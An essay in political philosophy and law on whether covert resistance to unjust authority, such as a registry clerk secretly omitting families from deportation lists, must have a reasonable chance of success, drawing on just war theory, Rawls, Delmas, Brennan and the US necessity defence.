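# Reasonable Chance of Success as a Condition on Covert Resistance

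## What covert resistance is and what its justification must show

Covert resistance is opposition to an authority through acts the resister means to hide from it. Examples include deceiving officials, falsifying records, committing sabotage in secret and leaking information anonymously. People have used such methods against slavery, conscription and deportation, under both tyrannies and largely legitimate governments. Most of these acts would ordinarily be wrong, because they involve lying, betraying a position of trust or destroying property, and usually breaking the law. The people who do them therefore need a justification.

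Part of that justification concerns results. Under the success condition, an otherwise wrongful act must have a reasonable chance of achieving the aim said to justify it. Just war theory, the body of thought about when war is morally permissible, applies this condition to war. Criminal law has a related test in the necessity defence, which is open to someone who broke the law to avert a greater harm.

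An invented case shows why the condition is hard to apply to secret acts. A clerk in a population registry must draw up a list of families for deportation every month. The deportations are a grave wrong. Each month the clerk leaves one family off, hands in the list as complete and tells nobody. If the clerk openly refused, the registry would give the work to somebody else.

Covert resistance involves secrecy from the authority, so the clerk's act would still be covert if an accomplice or the spared family knew about it. It would also still be covert if an inspector noticed it the next day, because the definition depends on what the resister intends. Resisters differ in what they hide. The clerk has to hide the act itself, since an omission works only while the registry overlooks it. A person who leaks documents anonymously hides their identity but wants the documents to be read as widely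 as possible.

### How it differs from open dissent

Most philosophical writing on principled lawbreaking concerns civil disobedience, and it usually starts from a definition by the political philosopher John Rawls. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defines it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change a law or policy. Those who practise it give fair notice, address the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Rawls compared it to public speech. The clerk, by contrast, is addressing no one and does not plan to change the deportation policy or accept a penalty.

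Rawls separated civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, which is noncompliance with a direct order or legal injunction. His examples include Jehovah's Witnesses who decline to salute the flag and soldiers who reject a manifestly immoral command. Refusers need not hope to persuade anybody, but the authorities know that they have refused. Rawls used the term "conscientious evasion" for noncompliance that people can conceal, such as secretly breaking a fugitive slave law. The clerk's conduct is close to evasion but goes further, because the clerk also supplies a false document.

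The clerk is also an official. When an official deliberately fails to carry out a duty of their office for reasons of conscience, philosophers call it rule departure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. For example, jurors may acquit a defendant because they think the law unjust. A rule departure often breaks no law, although falsifying an official register normally does.

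Whistleblowing is harder to classify. Public whistleblowers take responsibility by name for disclosing wrongdoing, while anonymous leakers do not. Edward Snowden secretly copied and leaked classified files on the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, then identified himself and defended what he had done. Some theorists cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman, count this as civil disobedience because they think taking responsibility afterwards is enough. Others reserve the word "civil" for acts that are open from the start, and treat the justification of covert acts as a separate question. For the success condition, the label matters less than how long the resister needs secrecy, which for Snowden was until the documents were out, whereas the clerk needs it every month.

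### The case for allowing covert disobedience

Rawls wrote about a nearly just democracy and set aside other forms of resistance, although he accepted that some of them are "surely justified". Two philosophers took up these other forms in books published in 2018.

In *A Duty to Resist*, Candice Delmas (2018) argued that four of the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law can also require disobedience where institutions are unjust. These are a natural duty to support just institutions, fairness towards others who do their share, a Samaritan duty to help people in danger, and the ties of membership in a political community. The duty to support just institutions, for example, cannot justify helping to advance an unjust policy. Someone who accepts a duty to rescue people from severe danger also has a reason to break a law that forbids the rescue.

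Delmas then argued that the disobedience need not be civil. Her category of uncivil disobedience includes principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. Some duties require secrecy. A review of her book *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that people who helped runaway slaves escape their pursuers had to act covertly and evasively. A chapter summary on the Page 99 Test (2018), a blog about books, lists covert disobedience among the obligations she defends even for citizens of basically legitimate states.

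Delmas described the duty as one that other considerations can outweigh and that leaves people discretion over when and how to act. It does not demand heroic self-sacrifice, but it rules out doing nothing. In *Candice Delmas*, a review of the book, Greenwood-Reeves (2019) listed Delmas's constraints on resisters, who must respect other people's lives and bodily integrity, their equal standing and the constitutional system of basic rights. He took her reasoning to cover deceiving immigration agents to protect undocumented migrants, which is close to what the clerk does.

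Jason Brennan reached a similar conclusion from the ethics of self-defence in *When All Else Fails*, and summarised the argument in Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*. Ordinary morality lets a person lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. It also permits deception, sabotage and even violence against an aggressor when someone reasonably believes they are necessary to prevent an imminent and severe injury. Brennan's "moral parity thesis" is that the same rules hold when the aggressor works for the government. His opponents must defend a "special immunity thesis", on which officials who commit an injustice enjoy more protection from lies and sabotage than private wrongdoers do.

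Brennan argued that special immunity cannot be defended on the ground that governments have authority and private wrongdoers have none. He doubted that any government has authority in the relevant sense, but he argued that even if citizens owe a government their taxes and jury service, it does not follow that they must let it commit severe injustices. His test case was the arrest of an escaped slave under the Fugitive Slave Act. He also distinguished defensive action from civil disobedience by its aim. A defender wants to stop a particular wrong and may have no view about how to reform the law. Brennan advised police officers ordered to enforce a bad law to "lie and say yes" and then not enforce it, and the clerk could follow the same advice.

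Neither argument is enough to justify the clerk's act. *When All Else Fails*, a sympathetic review of Brennan's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that moral parity does not imply that defensive action is often justified. That depends on whether the action would be effective and whether there are better alternatives, and Brennan took no position on either. Delmas's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observed that she refers at various points to a reasonable prospect of success and to proportionality. The two philosophers' arguments remove only the general objection that an act is impermissible simply because it is secret or because its target is the state.

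### Secrecy and accountability

The main objection to covert disobedience is that nobody can hold the resister to account. For Rawls, disobeying openly and accepting the penalty was a way to "give bond of one's sincerity", and he added that people find it hard to be sure of their own motives, let alone to convince others of them. A clerk who sold omissions for money would leave the same false lists as one who acted from conscience. Open disobedience also gives the majority a chance to change its mind or reply that the dissenter has the facts wrong. The clerk's fellow citizens get no such chance, and neither do the families still on the list, who might reasonably want to know how the clerk chose.

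Simone Sepe, in *When All Else Fails*, a review of Brennan's book, applied the point to institutions. If everyone came to regard lying by officials as permissible whenever an official believed it would prevent an injustice, listeners would expect strategic lies and discount whatever officials told them, honest or not. People with selfish motives could pass themselves off as principled resisters. Judges who misstated the law for good ends would undermine publicity, which Sepe, following the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, treated as part of the rule of law. Citizens would become, in his phrase, "unaccountable arbiters of justice".

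Brennan replies that the worry about bad judgement misunderstands human psychology, since people are far more likely to obey orders they should refuse than to resist orders they should obey. Delmas accepts that resisters will make mistakes but, according to Greenwood-Reeves, thinks informed and sincere inquiry is better than morally arbitrary obedience. These replies answer the charge that individuals are unreliable, but they do less to answer Sepe's point about trust, which would hold even if most resisters judged well.

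The strength of the objection depends on the authority being resisted. Sepe conceded that his criticism does not apply to brutal dictatorships, and Rawls's account of publicity presupposes a majority with a sense of justice to appeal to. A secret resister bypasses something of value if the government listens to open dissent and sometimes corrects itself, but much less if open dissent brings only punishment. A resister can also explain the act later, when the danger has passed, as Snowden did once his documents were safe, but will still have acted without advice. People who plan an open protest hear from allies and critics whether it is likely to work, while the clerk has to estimate the chances alone and has a strong motive to overestimate them.

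### Justification, excuse and the usual conditions

To justify an act is to show that it was permissible in the circumstances. To excuse it is to concede that it was wrong but show that the person deserves less blame or none. Coercion is a standard excuse. If a guard threatens the clerk's children unless the clerk adds an innocent family to the list, adding the family may still be wrong, but few people would condemn the clerk for it. The difference also matters to third parties. A colleague who discovers a justified omission may help conceal it, but helping with a merely excusable act is assisting in a wrong.

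The success condition is a condition on justification, and it concerns the prospects at the time of acting. A clerk who had good prospects but failed through bad luck can still have been justified. If the condition is sound, a clerk who had no prospects was not justified, but might be excused by fear, exhaustion or an honest misjudgement of the odds. Brennan's rule depends on what the defender reasonably believes, so a reasonable mistake about the odds could leave the act justified, while stricter views hold that such a mistake only excuses it.

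Four conditions recur in discussions of when an otherwise wrongful act of resistance is justified:

- Just cause: the act must oppose a wrong serious enough to warrant it.
- Last resort: no acceptable alternative would have averted the harm.
- Proportionality: the harm that the act does must not be excessive compared with the harm it averts.
- Chance of success: the act must have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.

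The last of these conditions is distinct from the others, though it is easily confused with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, treats last resort and a reasonable chance of success as two parts of a single requirement of necessity, but an act can meet one and fail the other. Suppose that a second office checks the clerk's list against the census every evening and restores any missing family. The deportations are as grave a wrong as before, and the omission itself hurts nobody. The clerk has no better option, because appeals go unanswered and refusal would only bring in a replacement. The omission achieves nothing, but it still meets the condition of last resort, which compares an act with its alternatives, because every alternative is useless too. Proportionality is closer to the question of success, since an act that averts nothing has no benefit to weigh against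 its harm. Yet people often judge proportionality by what an act would avert if it worked, and that leaves open how likely it is to work.

Rawls wrote that people who have a right to engage in civil disobedience may still be unwise to use it if they only provoke the majority's "harsh retaliation". On this view, poor prospects make disobedience imprudent but not wrong. The success condition is stricter because it makes the right to act depend partly on the prospects of success.

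### What secrecy adds to the problem

Open resisters can gain from the authority's attention. Delmas opens her book with the Freedom Riders, Black and White activists who in 1961 rode buses together through the segregated American South. Mobs beat them, police arrested them, and they never reached New Orleans, their destination. But they needed people to see what happened to them, and national television showed the attack on them in Montgomery. The US Attorney General petitioned the federal commission in charge of interstate transport, and the commission's enforcement effectively integrated interstate travel on 1 November 1961.

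Other acts work only if the authority does not see them coming. Even some open protesters rely on a little secrecy. If anti-nuclear activists announce that they will trespass on a military base, the police will be waiting at the fence. The clerk's chance of success depends entirely on secrecy, because an open refusal would spare no family, while a secret omission may spare one every month.

Covert resistance can also fail by being discovered, which open resistance cannot. A government can ignore or crush a public protest, but it cannot defeat one just by finding out about it. Once the registry discovers the clerk's omissions, however, they stop, and an inspector can compare the old lists with the register to work out which families the clerk left off.

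## The chance of success in just war theory

Someone planning to resist in secret has to judge whether the chance of success is high enough to justify the attempt. Theologians and philosophers have debated that judgement for about five hundred years, but usually for a ruler deciding whether to go to war. How much of their reasoning applies to a clerk or a forger resisting covertly depends on why a hopeless war is thought to be wrong.

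### From moral certainty to a reasonable prospect

Early Christian accounts of just war had no success condition. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas required a legitimate authority, a just cause and an intention to promote good and avoid evil, according to Faraco (2025), in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War*. Cardinal Cajetan, a commentator on Aquinas who died in 1534, added that a ruler must be morally certain of winning. Moral certainty is weaker than the certainty of arithmetic but requires more than probability. In First Things' *Does Just War Doctrine Require Moral Certainty?*, the philosopher Edward Feser gives the example of a hunter, who may not fire into a bush merely because there is probably nobody behind it.

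Modern writers often credit Cajetan's requirement that a ruler be certain of victory to Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit whose treatment of war was published in 1621, after his death, and appears in English in *Selections from Three Works*. Suárez read Aquinas through Cajetan's commentary but did not always agree with it, as Schwartz (2011) notes in *Suárez on just war*, and he disagreed with it about this requirement. An essay on Ukraine in the online journal Public Discourse quotes the reason Suárez gave for the requirement, that a ruler who fights without such certainty exposes the state to losses greater than any gains. But he thought the requirement too strict, because certainty about victory is impossible to attain and, if rulers had to have it, "a weaker sovereign could never declare war upon a stronger". He held instead that a ruler who attacks should normally have at least an even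 chance of winning, while a ruler who is defending the state may fight against worse odds, because defence is not a matter of choice.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made a similar distinction four years later. One chapter of his *De iure belli ac pacis* lists reasons not to wage war even when one has a right to. One of its headings advises anyone who is not much the stronger party to refrain from exacting punishment, and a punitive war, like an attack, is a war of choice.

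Present-day versions of the condition usually drop the distinction between attack and defence and ask for less than certainty. Paragraph 2309 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* requires "serious prospects of success" before a nation may defend itself by military force. Secular philosophers generally speak of a "reasonable prospect". The condition has never become part of international law. The United Nations Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack whether or not it is likely to win.

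### Resistance to one's own rulers

Suárez also held that war between a people and its ruler is not evil in itself. On Faraco's account, he regarded a tyrant as the aggressor and held that the community could defend itself and take back the power it had given the ruler on condition that he govern justly. But he gave this right to the whole community, acting on the common counsel of its cities and leading men. A clerk or saboteur who acts in secret has no such counsel, and Suárez allowed private persons to use force only within the limits of just defence, never for revenge.

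The modern Catholic statement is paragraph 2243, which appears in the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*. It permits armed resistance to oppression by a political authority only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The violation of fundamental rights is certain, grave and prolonged.
2. The resisters have exhausted every other means of redress.
3. The resistance will not provoke worse disorders.
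4. There is "well-founded hope of success".
5. Nobody can reasonably foresee a better solution.

The paragraph lists hope of success and the avoidance of worse disorders as separate requirements, and resistance can meet one without the other. A plot may be almost certain to kill a dictator but also to start a civil war. A few students who attack a barracks with hunting rifles may have no hope of bringing down the regime, yet cause no disorder beyond their own arrest. Because the paragraph requires both, resisters cannot make up for a poor chance of success by showing that failure would do little damage. How far they must answer for disorders that the regime causes is a further question.

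Paragraph 2243 covers only armed resistance. The paragraph before it obliges citizens in conscience not to follow directives that violate the moral order or fundamental rights, and it sets no condition about the chance of success. A clerk who openly refused to draw up the deportation list would be doing what that paragraph requires, even if the refusal saved nobody. Falsifying the list is harder to classify, because it goes beyond refusal but does not involve arms. Whether the success condition applies to unarmed covert resistance depends on the reasons for having that condition.

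### Why long odds might make resistance wrong

The simpler reason is that hopeless wars do pointless harm. Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, gives an argument that runs as follows:

1. War destroys lives and property on both sides.
2. Harm on that scale needs a good result to justify it.
3. A war with no realistic chance of achieving its cause does the harm without the good result.
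4. Such a war is therefore wrong, even if its cause is just.

Some theorists regard the condition as a prudential check on otherwise justifiable wars. Eckert objects that a state fighting a hopeless war does more than bring harm on itself, which is "suicidal and imprudent". It also imposes harm on the other state, which is "homicidal and unjust". This may explain why Rawls could call hopeless civil disobedience unwise without calling it wrong, since nonviolent protest does not impose that kind of harm on anyone.

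The argument applies only to acts that do serious harm. A saboteur who derails a train may kill the driver, and if the derailment has no chance of stopping the deportations, the driver has died for nothing. The clerk's omission normally hurts nobody, but it would if the deportation office had to fill a quota, because the office would replace each omitted family with another.

The third premise is plainly true if a war has no chance of success. If the chance is one in twenty, the war may still achieve its cause, and the question is whether that chance is worth the harm. The argument from pointless harm therefore gives a reason to weigh the chance of success against the harm, but it does not by itself show that there is a minimum chance below which every war is wrong.

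Another reason for the success condition concerns the people whose lives a leader puts at risk. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, observes that most people think someone may fight off an attacker even with little prospect of success, while just war theory forbids a state to fight on such odds. Many contemporary theorists think war differs from individual self-defence only in scale. Uniacke defends the contrast, arguing that the success condition rests on assumptions about political authority and responsibility that do not apply to people defending themselves.

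Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, makes a similar case in more detail. Soldiers fight because their superiors order them to, and civilians suffer from a war whether or not they wanted it. With those details filled in, the argument can be put like this:

1. People may risk their own lives on long odds, because the lives are theirs to risk.
2. Leaders who go to war risk the lives of their soldiers and civilians.
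3. Leaders owe it to these people not to waste their lives.
4. Fighting with a very poor chance of success wastes them.
5. Leaders therefore need a reasonable prospect of success, although a lone defender does not.

Here the main victims of a hopeless war are the people on the leader's own side. A leader could wrong these people by fighting it even if the enemy soldiers deserved all the harm they suffered.

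### A lone forger and a network

Suppose a forger working alone writes release orders for prisoners whom the regime is about to shoot. Each order has one chance in fifty of getting a prisoner out. If a guard spots the forgery, the prisoners are no worse off, but the regime executes the forger. On Uniacke's rationale, the forger does nothing wrong because they have no authority over anyone and risk only their own life. Lang observes that we admire a weak person's courage in standing up to a stronger attacker, and most people would feel the same about the forger. The forger is defending others, but this makes little difference because the prisoners would presumably prefer one chance in fifty to none.

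Now suppose the forger belongs to a network, with couriers who carry the papers and householders who hide fugitives. If the police catch one courier, they can trace the rest. They will also arrest the tenants upstairs, who know nothing about the fugitives below them, and the civil servant whose official stamp somebody borrowed.

The duty not to waste lives more plausibly comes from putting other people's lives at risk than from holding political authority. If it came from authority, the network's organisers, who hold no office, would not have the duty and could risk their neighbours' lives more freely than an elected government could, which is hard to accept. The philosopher Helen Frowe reaches the same result without mentioning authority. As Neilsen (2023) reports in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, Frowe thinks it wrong for an individual to use self-defence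 that is probably futile if it exposes bystanders to significant harm.

Consent also matters. The couriers and householders joined knowing that the work was dangerous, so the organisers may accept worse odds on their behalf than on behalf of the tenants. Neilsen suggests that a population may have the right to decide for itself whether to fight a war on poor odds. Lang also gives some weight to popular support, provided that citizens have adequate information about the odds.

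Secrecy makes that kind of consent difficult to get. The organisers cannot ask the tenants upstairs without revealing the network to them, and a careful organiser tells the couriers as little as possible so that they have little to betray. A government can at least debate a war in public and watch how people respond. The success condition is therefore stricter for the network than for the forger, and arguably stricter than for a government that has public support.

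The registry clerk's case is closer to the forger's. The families left off the list never agreed to be omitted, but the alternative was deportation. The clerk must still consider colleagues whom investigators might punish for the missing names.

### How likely is likely enough

Writers who accept the condition rarely give a numerical threshold for it. Requiring moral certainty of victory would rule out nearly all resistance, and hardly anyone now defends that standard.

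In 2026, during a dispute among American Catholics about the US war on Iran, Feser gave moral certainty a different role. He argued in First Things that leaders must be morally certain that a war has serious prospects of success, but need not be certain that it will succeed. *Misunderstanding the “just cause” condition of just war doctrine* (Feser, 2026), a second article, cites Catholic manuals that treat a "fair hope of success" as part of just cause. On that view, a hopeless war has no just cause, however good its aims sound. Some readers objected in the comments that a judgement about success can only be an estimate of probability.

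However, a person can be certain about a probability, such as a fair die's one in six chance of landing on four. Few estimates about war or sabotage are as certain, but Feser's standard usefully separates the chance of success from the quality of the evidence for it. Two saboteurs may both put the chance of wrecking a signal box at one in three, one after watching the guards for months and the other because of a rumour, but only the first has any claim to be sure that the prospects are serious.

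In *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion*, Harbour (2011) also focuses mainly on evidence, and prefers the word "probability" to "hope" or "chance" because it is less vague and sets a stricter standard. Almost any war offers some hope. In an example that Buzar (2024) recounts in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*, an unexpected storm in 1588 sharply reduced the Spanish Armada's chance of defeating England, but the British could not reasonably have counted on another storm if Germany had invaded in 1940.

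Buzar thinks the people of Melos, a small Greek island, made this kind of mistake. In 416 BC the Athenians arrived with an overwhelming force and told them to submit or face destruction. The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and in Sparta, a land power with little reason to take on the Athenian fleet, and the Athenians destroyed them. The Catechism does use the word "hope", but requires it to be "well-founded", which would have excluded the Melians' confidence too.

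Lang's standard is more lenient than Harbour's. He takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low", so a defender's plan with a one-in-five chance of success might meet his standard but not Harbour's.

The problem with any fixed minimum is that the same odds seem good enough for some purposes but not for others. One chance in five seems too low if people would die in an attempt to recover stolen furniture, but high enough if the aim is to stop a massacre. This suggests a sliding scale, on which a lower chance of success is acceptable when the harm to be averted is worse. In the simplest version, the act is acceptable if *p* × *B* is at least as great as *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the harm that the act would avert if it worked, and *C* is the harm that the attempt is expected to do. The lowest acceptable chance is therefore *C* divided by *B*.

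Suppose a plan to derail a train would probably kill two innocent railway workers. The plan needs a 20 per cent chance of success if it would save ten people, but only a 0.2 per cent chance if it would save a thousand. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and the scale can allow for that. If each death the saboteur causes counts as much as five that the saboteur fails to prevent, the required chances rise to 100 per cent and 1 per cent.

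The sliding scale also explains an exception that several writers allow. Michael Walzer, a leading just war theorist, holds that a community may fight against poor odds in a "supreme emergency", when its survival is at stake. Buzar goes further and argues that the condition lapses entirely in a defensive war for survival. Buzar thinks Melos was not in that position, because if it had submitted, it would have lost its independence in foreign affairs but continued to exist. The sliding scale gives a similar answer without an exception. People who are going to die anyway lose little if an attempt fails, so even a small chance of success is enough. Lang similarly warns threatened states against decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter, unless the population already faces killing or enslavement.

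The scale is least reliable when the chance of success is very small. With enough lives at stake, it permits almost any gamble, and no saboteur can tell from the evidence whether a plot has a 0.2 per cent or a 0.02 per cent chance. A resister who wants the plot to go ahead will tend to pick the higher figure. The scale therefore needs something like Harbour's standard of evidence alongside it. High stakes can justify acting on a small chance of success, but only if the resister has good grounds for thinking the chance is at least as high as it seems.

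### Whether proportionality already does the work

If the required chance of success depends on the stakes, the success condition seems to be part of proportionality. Pruss (2022), in *The probability of success condition for a just war*, argued that it is nothing more. If a war is unlikely to succeed, its expected harms will usually exceed its expected benefits, so proportionality will already rule it out. We can test the separate condition only in cases where success is unlikely but the attempt is still proportionate.

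Pruss described two cases in which going to war has only a 1 per cent chance of success. In the first, an enemy has fired its only missile at a magnificent cathedral, and the defending country sends its only soldier to redirect the missile into the sea. If she fails, the enemy will probably capture her unharmed. In the second, a country has a single faulty missile with which to stop a genocide in its neighbour's territory. The missile has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the right headquarters and ending the killing, and otherwise it will explode harmlessly at sea. Pruss thought that going to war was justified in both cases. He concluded that theorists should stop treating a reasonable chance of success as a requirement and keep it only as a rule of thumb.

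His argument is persuasive in the clerk's case. Suppose the second office's evening check fails to restore a missing family one time in 100. If a failed omission harms nobody, it would be strange to tell the clerk not to bother because the chance of success is too low. The lie still needs a justification, but a 1 per cent chance of saving a family from a grave wrong seems enough.

In a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, McInerney (2019) disagrees with the redundancy argument, denying that proportionality can absorb the success condition. There are at least two reasons to keep the conditions separate. One comes from a commenter on Pruss's post, who pointed out that his cases assume good knowledge of what failure would bring. If nobody knows how the captors would react, an attempt may look proportionate on the foreseeable harms and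 still end in disaster. A low chance of success is then a reason for caution, because it makes the unknown outcome the likely one. Covert resisters are often in this position, since they may have little idea what the authority would do if it found them out.

The other ground comes from Uniacke's rationale. A proportionality calculation compares total harms with total benefits, but the organisers of the network owe something to the tenants upstairs in particular. A plan could do more good than harm overall and still risk the tenants' lives at odds they would have refused. This supports a separate success condition for people who put others at risk, but gives no reason to impose one on the lone forger.

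Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, worked out in more detail how the chance of success enters into the comparison of harms. Necessity here means a moral limit on defensive harm, not the criminal law's necessity defence. The simple view, that a defender who can avert a threat by doing less harm must do so, fails when the options differ in how likely they are to work. In Lazar's example, a defender has a 0.5 chance of surviving by disarming an attacker, which would break the attacker's rib, and a 0.9 chance by shooting the attacker dead. A rule of choosing the least harmful option that might work would require the defender to try disarming the attacker, even if the chance of survival were only 0.1.

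Lazar argues that setting a minimum chance of success does not solve the problem. A threshold may be a useful heuristic, but any particular figure is arbitrary. Letting the defender pick the proportionate option with the best chance of success does not work either. If disarming the attacker had a 0.85 chance of working, the defender would be allowed to kill someone to raise that chance to 0.9.

Lazar's solution is to compare the options in pairs, asking whether the additional harm risked by the more harmful option is worth the additional harm it is likely to avert. In Lazar's example, the numbers already allow for probability and for who suffers the harm. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, and another inflicts 15 and averts 14, the second is unnecessary, because 5 more units of harm avert only 4. On this account, proportionality requires comparing an option with doing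 no harm at all, and necessity also requires comparing it with every other available option.

The difference matters to someone choosing between methods of covert resistance. Suppose the clerk can expect to save eight families over a year by leaving names off the list. Burning down the registry would have a one in five chance of saving 45 families, or nine on average, and an even chance of killing the night watchman. The fire might seem proportionate compared with doing nothing, but compared with leaving names off the list, it would save one more family on average while adding an even chance of killing an innocent man. Many people who would accept the fire if it were the only option would reject it if the clerk could leave names off the list instead.

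Like Brennan, Lazar assesses all of this from the standpoint of a reasonable person in the defender's place. A defender who shoots an attacker may be acting permissibly even if pressing a hidden button would have raised a barrier between them, as long as the defender had no way of knowing about the button.

### The advantage to the strong

Suárez saw that a strict success condition would forbid weak rulers from ever challenging strong ones. Lang states the modern objection as "The bigger the bully, the less morally acceptable it is to resist him." If that were right, aggressors would have a reason to become so powerful that resisting them was wrong as well as unwise, which comes close to the doctrine that might is right. The objection is stronger for covert resistance. A regime can lower every resister's chances by employing more informers and inspectors, so the more closely it watches its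 subjects, the fewer of them could justifiably resist.

Lang replies that war is unlike a boxing match because the people who suffer in a hopeless defence are soldiers under orders and civilians. Their lives are not worth less when the enemy is strong, and the aggressor remains in the wrong whatever the victim decides to do. McInerney likewise rejects the charge that the condition gives the United States, as the dominant power, a kind of moral immunity.

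Lang's reply works for anyone who commands other people or puts them in danger, but it gives the lone forger no reason to stop when the police become more efficient. It also means that an aggressor that expects its victims to surrender on principle still gains by being strong. Some theorists respond by counting deterrence or honour as aims that even the losing side can achieve, and Belgium in 1914 is a standard example. This changes the definition of success but not the odds a defender needs.

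The weaker party does not always have poor odds. By 1995 rebels in Sierra Leone had come within twenty kilometres of the capital, and the national army could not stop them. The government then hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company. As Eckert recounts, the company's small force helped the army secure the capital and retake the mining areas, and the rebels agreed to a peace accord in November 1996. The accord required the company to leave, and by the following May the government had fallen. Eckert argues that an estimate of a state's or rebel movement's chances should include the outside help it can obtain.

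Secrecy can improve a weak group's chance of success. Unarmed officials could not defeat a deportation office in a fight, but one of them may be able to save a family by leaving its name off a list. The condition of reasonable chance of success may therefore permit weak groups to resist covertly even when it rules out an open uprising.

### Ukraine and the proposal to abandon the principle

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most analysts expected a quick Russian victory, and some thought Kyiv would fall within a week. The Ukrainians held Kyiv and pushed the Russians back. If analysts' forecasts determined whether a war met the success condition, Ukraine's defence would have failed it at the start.

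Neilsen used Ukraine's defence to challenge both main schools of just war theory. Revisionists such as Frowe, who judge war by the same standards as individual self-defence, require a reasonable prospect of success, so they would apparently have had to call Ukraine's defence wrong. Traditionalists such as Walzer treat it as a consideration that a strong enough cause can override. Neilsen asked why it should be a condition at all if leaders can set it aside so easily. Neilsen suggested either redefining success to include outcomes such as a stalemate or removing the condition from the rules on going to war. It might fit better among the rules on how to fight, where it would forbid ordering soldiers to certain death in a futile attack.

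The essay in Public Discourse defends the principle by arguing that the political and military leaders in charge should judge the prospects, and that Zelenskyy and his commanders judged that they could stop the attack. That answers the charge that the principle condemned Ukraine, but it leaves the decision to people with a strong motive to think they can win. Buzar answers that Ukraine would have had the right to fight even if the pessimists had been correct, because its survival was at stake.

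Neither side can rely on the outcome, because the condition concerns the prospects at the time of the decision. The better criticism of the forecasts is that they left out the Ukrainians' morale and the foreign aid that arrived once they had shown they would fight, both of which Neilsen points to. Open resistance can improve its own prospects in this way, but covert resistance mostly cannot, because potential allies do not see it.

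The most direct attack on the principle is *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security* (2024), published in *The Review of Faith & International Affairs*, which argues that it may be time to abandon the principle. According to the article, the principle may have little moral value for states defending themselves, and it entrenches existing differences in power. The article also argues that nobody knows enough about what decides wars to estimate the chance of success, that few theorists have the required military and political knowledge, and that a scientific-sounding test may distort what is a matter of judgement.

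Joustra's (2024) introduction to the same issue, *Making Sense of ‘Likelihood of Succeed’ in the Just War Tradition*, took a more moderate view. It concluded that the principle makes sense only as part of the wider tradition and its concern for justice in practice, which would rule out using it as a free-standing calculation. A further reply is that abandoning the principle would not end the need for forecasts. Leaders who asked only whether a war was proportionate would still have to estimate what it was likely to achieve, using the same uncertain knowledge.

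Small acts of covert resistance partly avoid the problem of forecasting. A government usually has to commit its soldiers before it learns how well they will do, but the clerk can leave one family off the list in the first month and see whether the name reappears before leaving off another.

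## The causal link in the necessity defence

Covert resisters who are caught and plead necessity have to defend their estimate of success in court. The classic cases of necessity are emergencies, such as a prisoner escaping from a burning jail or a hiker breaking into an empty cabin in a snowstorm. As in just war theory, the act must have had some prospect of averting the threatened harm, however grave that harm was. This link between the act and preventing the harm is called the causal nexus.

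Much of the American case law on the causal link comes from people who protested openly. Cohan (2007) writes in *Civil Disobedience and the Necessity Defense* that protesters often raise the defence mainly to air their cause in front of a jury, and that acquittal may be a low priority for them. That has made many judges suspicious of the defence. But the tests that judges developed for protesters also apply to a saboteur or a leaker.

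### The elements of the defence

Schwartz (2008), in *Is There a Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?*, took the definition used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, as typical of federal law. Defendants must offer evidence that:

1. they faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one;
2. the harm they were trying to prevent was imminent;
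3. they "reasonably anticipated a direct causal relationship" between the act and the averting of the harm;
4. they had no legal alternative to breaking the law.

Imminent harm is close at hand rather than remote or speculative. The fourth element, the lack of a legal alternative, is the law's version of last resort, and courts disagree about whether an alternative that has repeatedly failed still counts. If the evidence falls short on any of the four elements, the judge may refuse to let the jury consider the defence.

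Federal law may not contain this defence. Schwartz found that the Supreme Court had avoided deciding the point and that lower courts had dealt with it inconsistently, although the defence is widely available in state courts.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, has a different version of the defence. Section 3.02 covers conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm to themselves or someone else. It applies if that harm is greater than the harm that the law they break is meant to prevent, if no other legal provision deals with the situation, and if the legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out.

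The Code includes the causal link in the word "necessary" rather than in a separate element, and the test is what the person believed. The belief does not have to be reasonable, but under a further subsection someone who was careless in judging the necessity cannot use the defence against a charge for which carelessness is enough to convict. *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) explains that the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was greater.

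Suppose the registry clerk honestly but foolishly believed that leaving a family off the list would save it, though anyone else in the office could have told the clerk that the evening check would restore the name. The clerk could still raise the Code's defence against a charge of knowingly falsifying a record, but would fail the third element of the federal test. Few American defendants benefit from the Code's more generous rule. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that most states had refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the rest had added significant restrictions.

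### What counts as reasonable anticipation

The word "anticipated" means that the causal link is judged as of the time of the act. A householder who pulls down a neighbour's shed to make a firebreak can raise the defence even if the wind changes and the fire jumps the gap. A vandal who pulls down the same shed out of spite and happens to stop a fire cannot, because he did not anticipate that effect.

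The jury instructions that federal judges use in the western states also take this standpoint. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, jurors decide whether the defendant reasonably anticipated that the conduct would prevent the harm. A neighbouring Ninth Circuit instruction, for defendants who acted under an unlawful threat of death or serious injury, omits reasonable anticipation and requires that there "was a direct causal relationship". Read literally, it could deny the defence to someone whose sensible plan failed.

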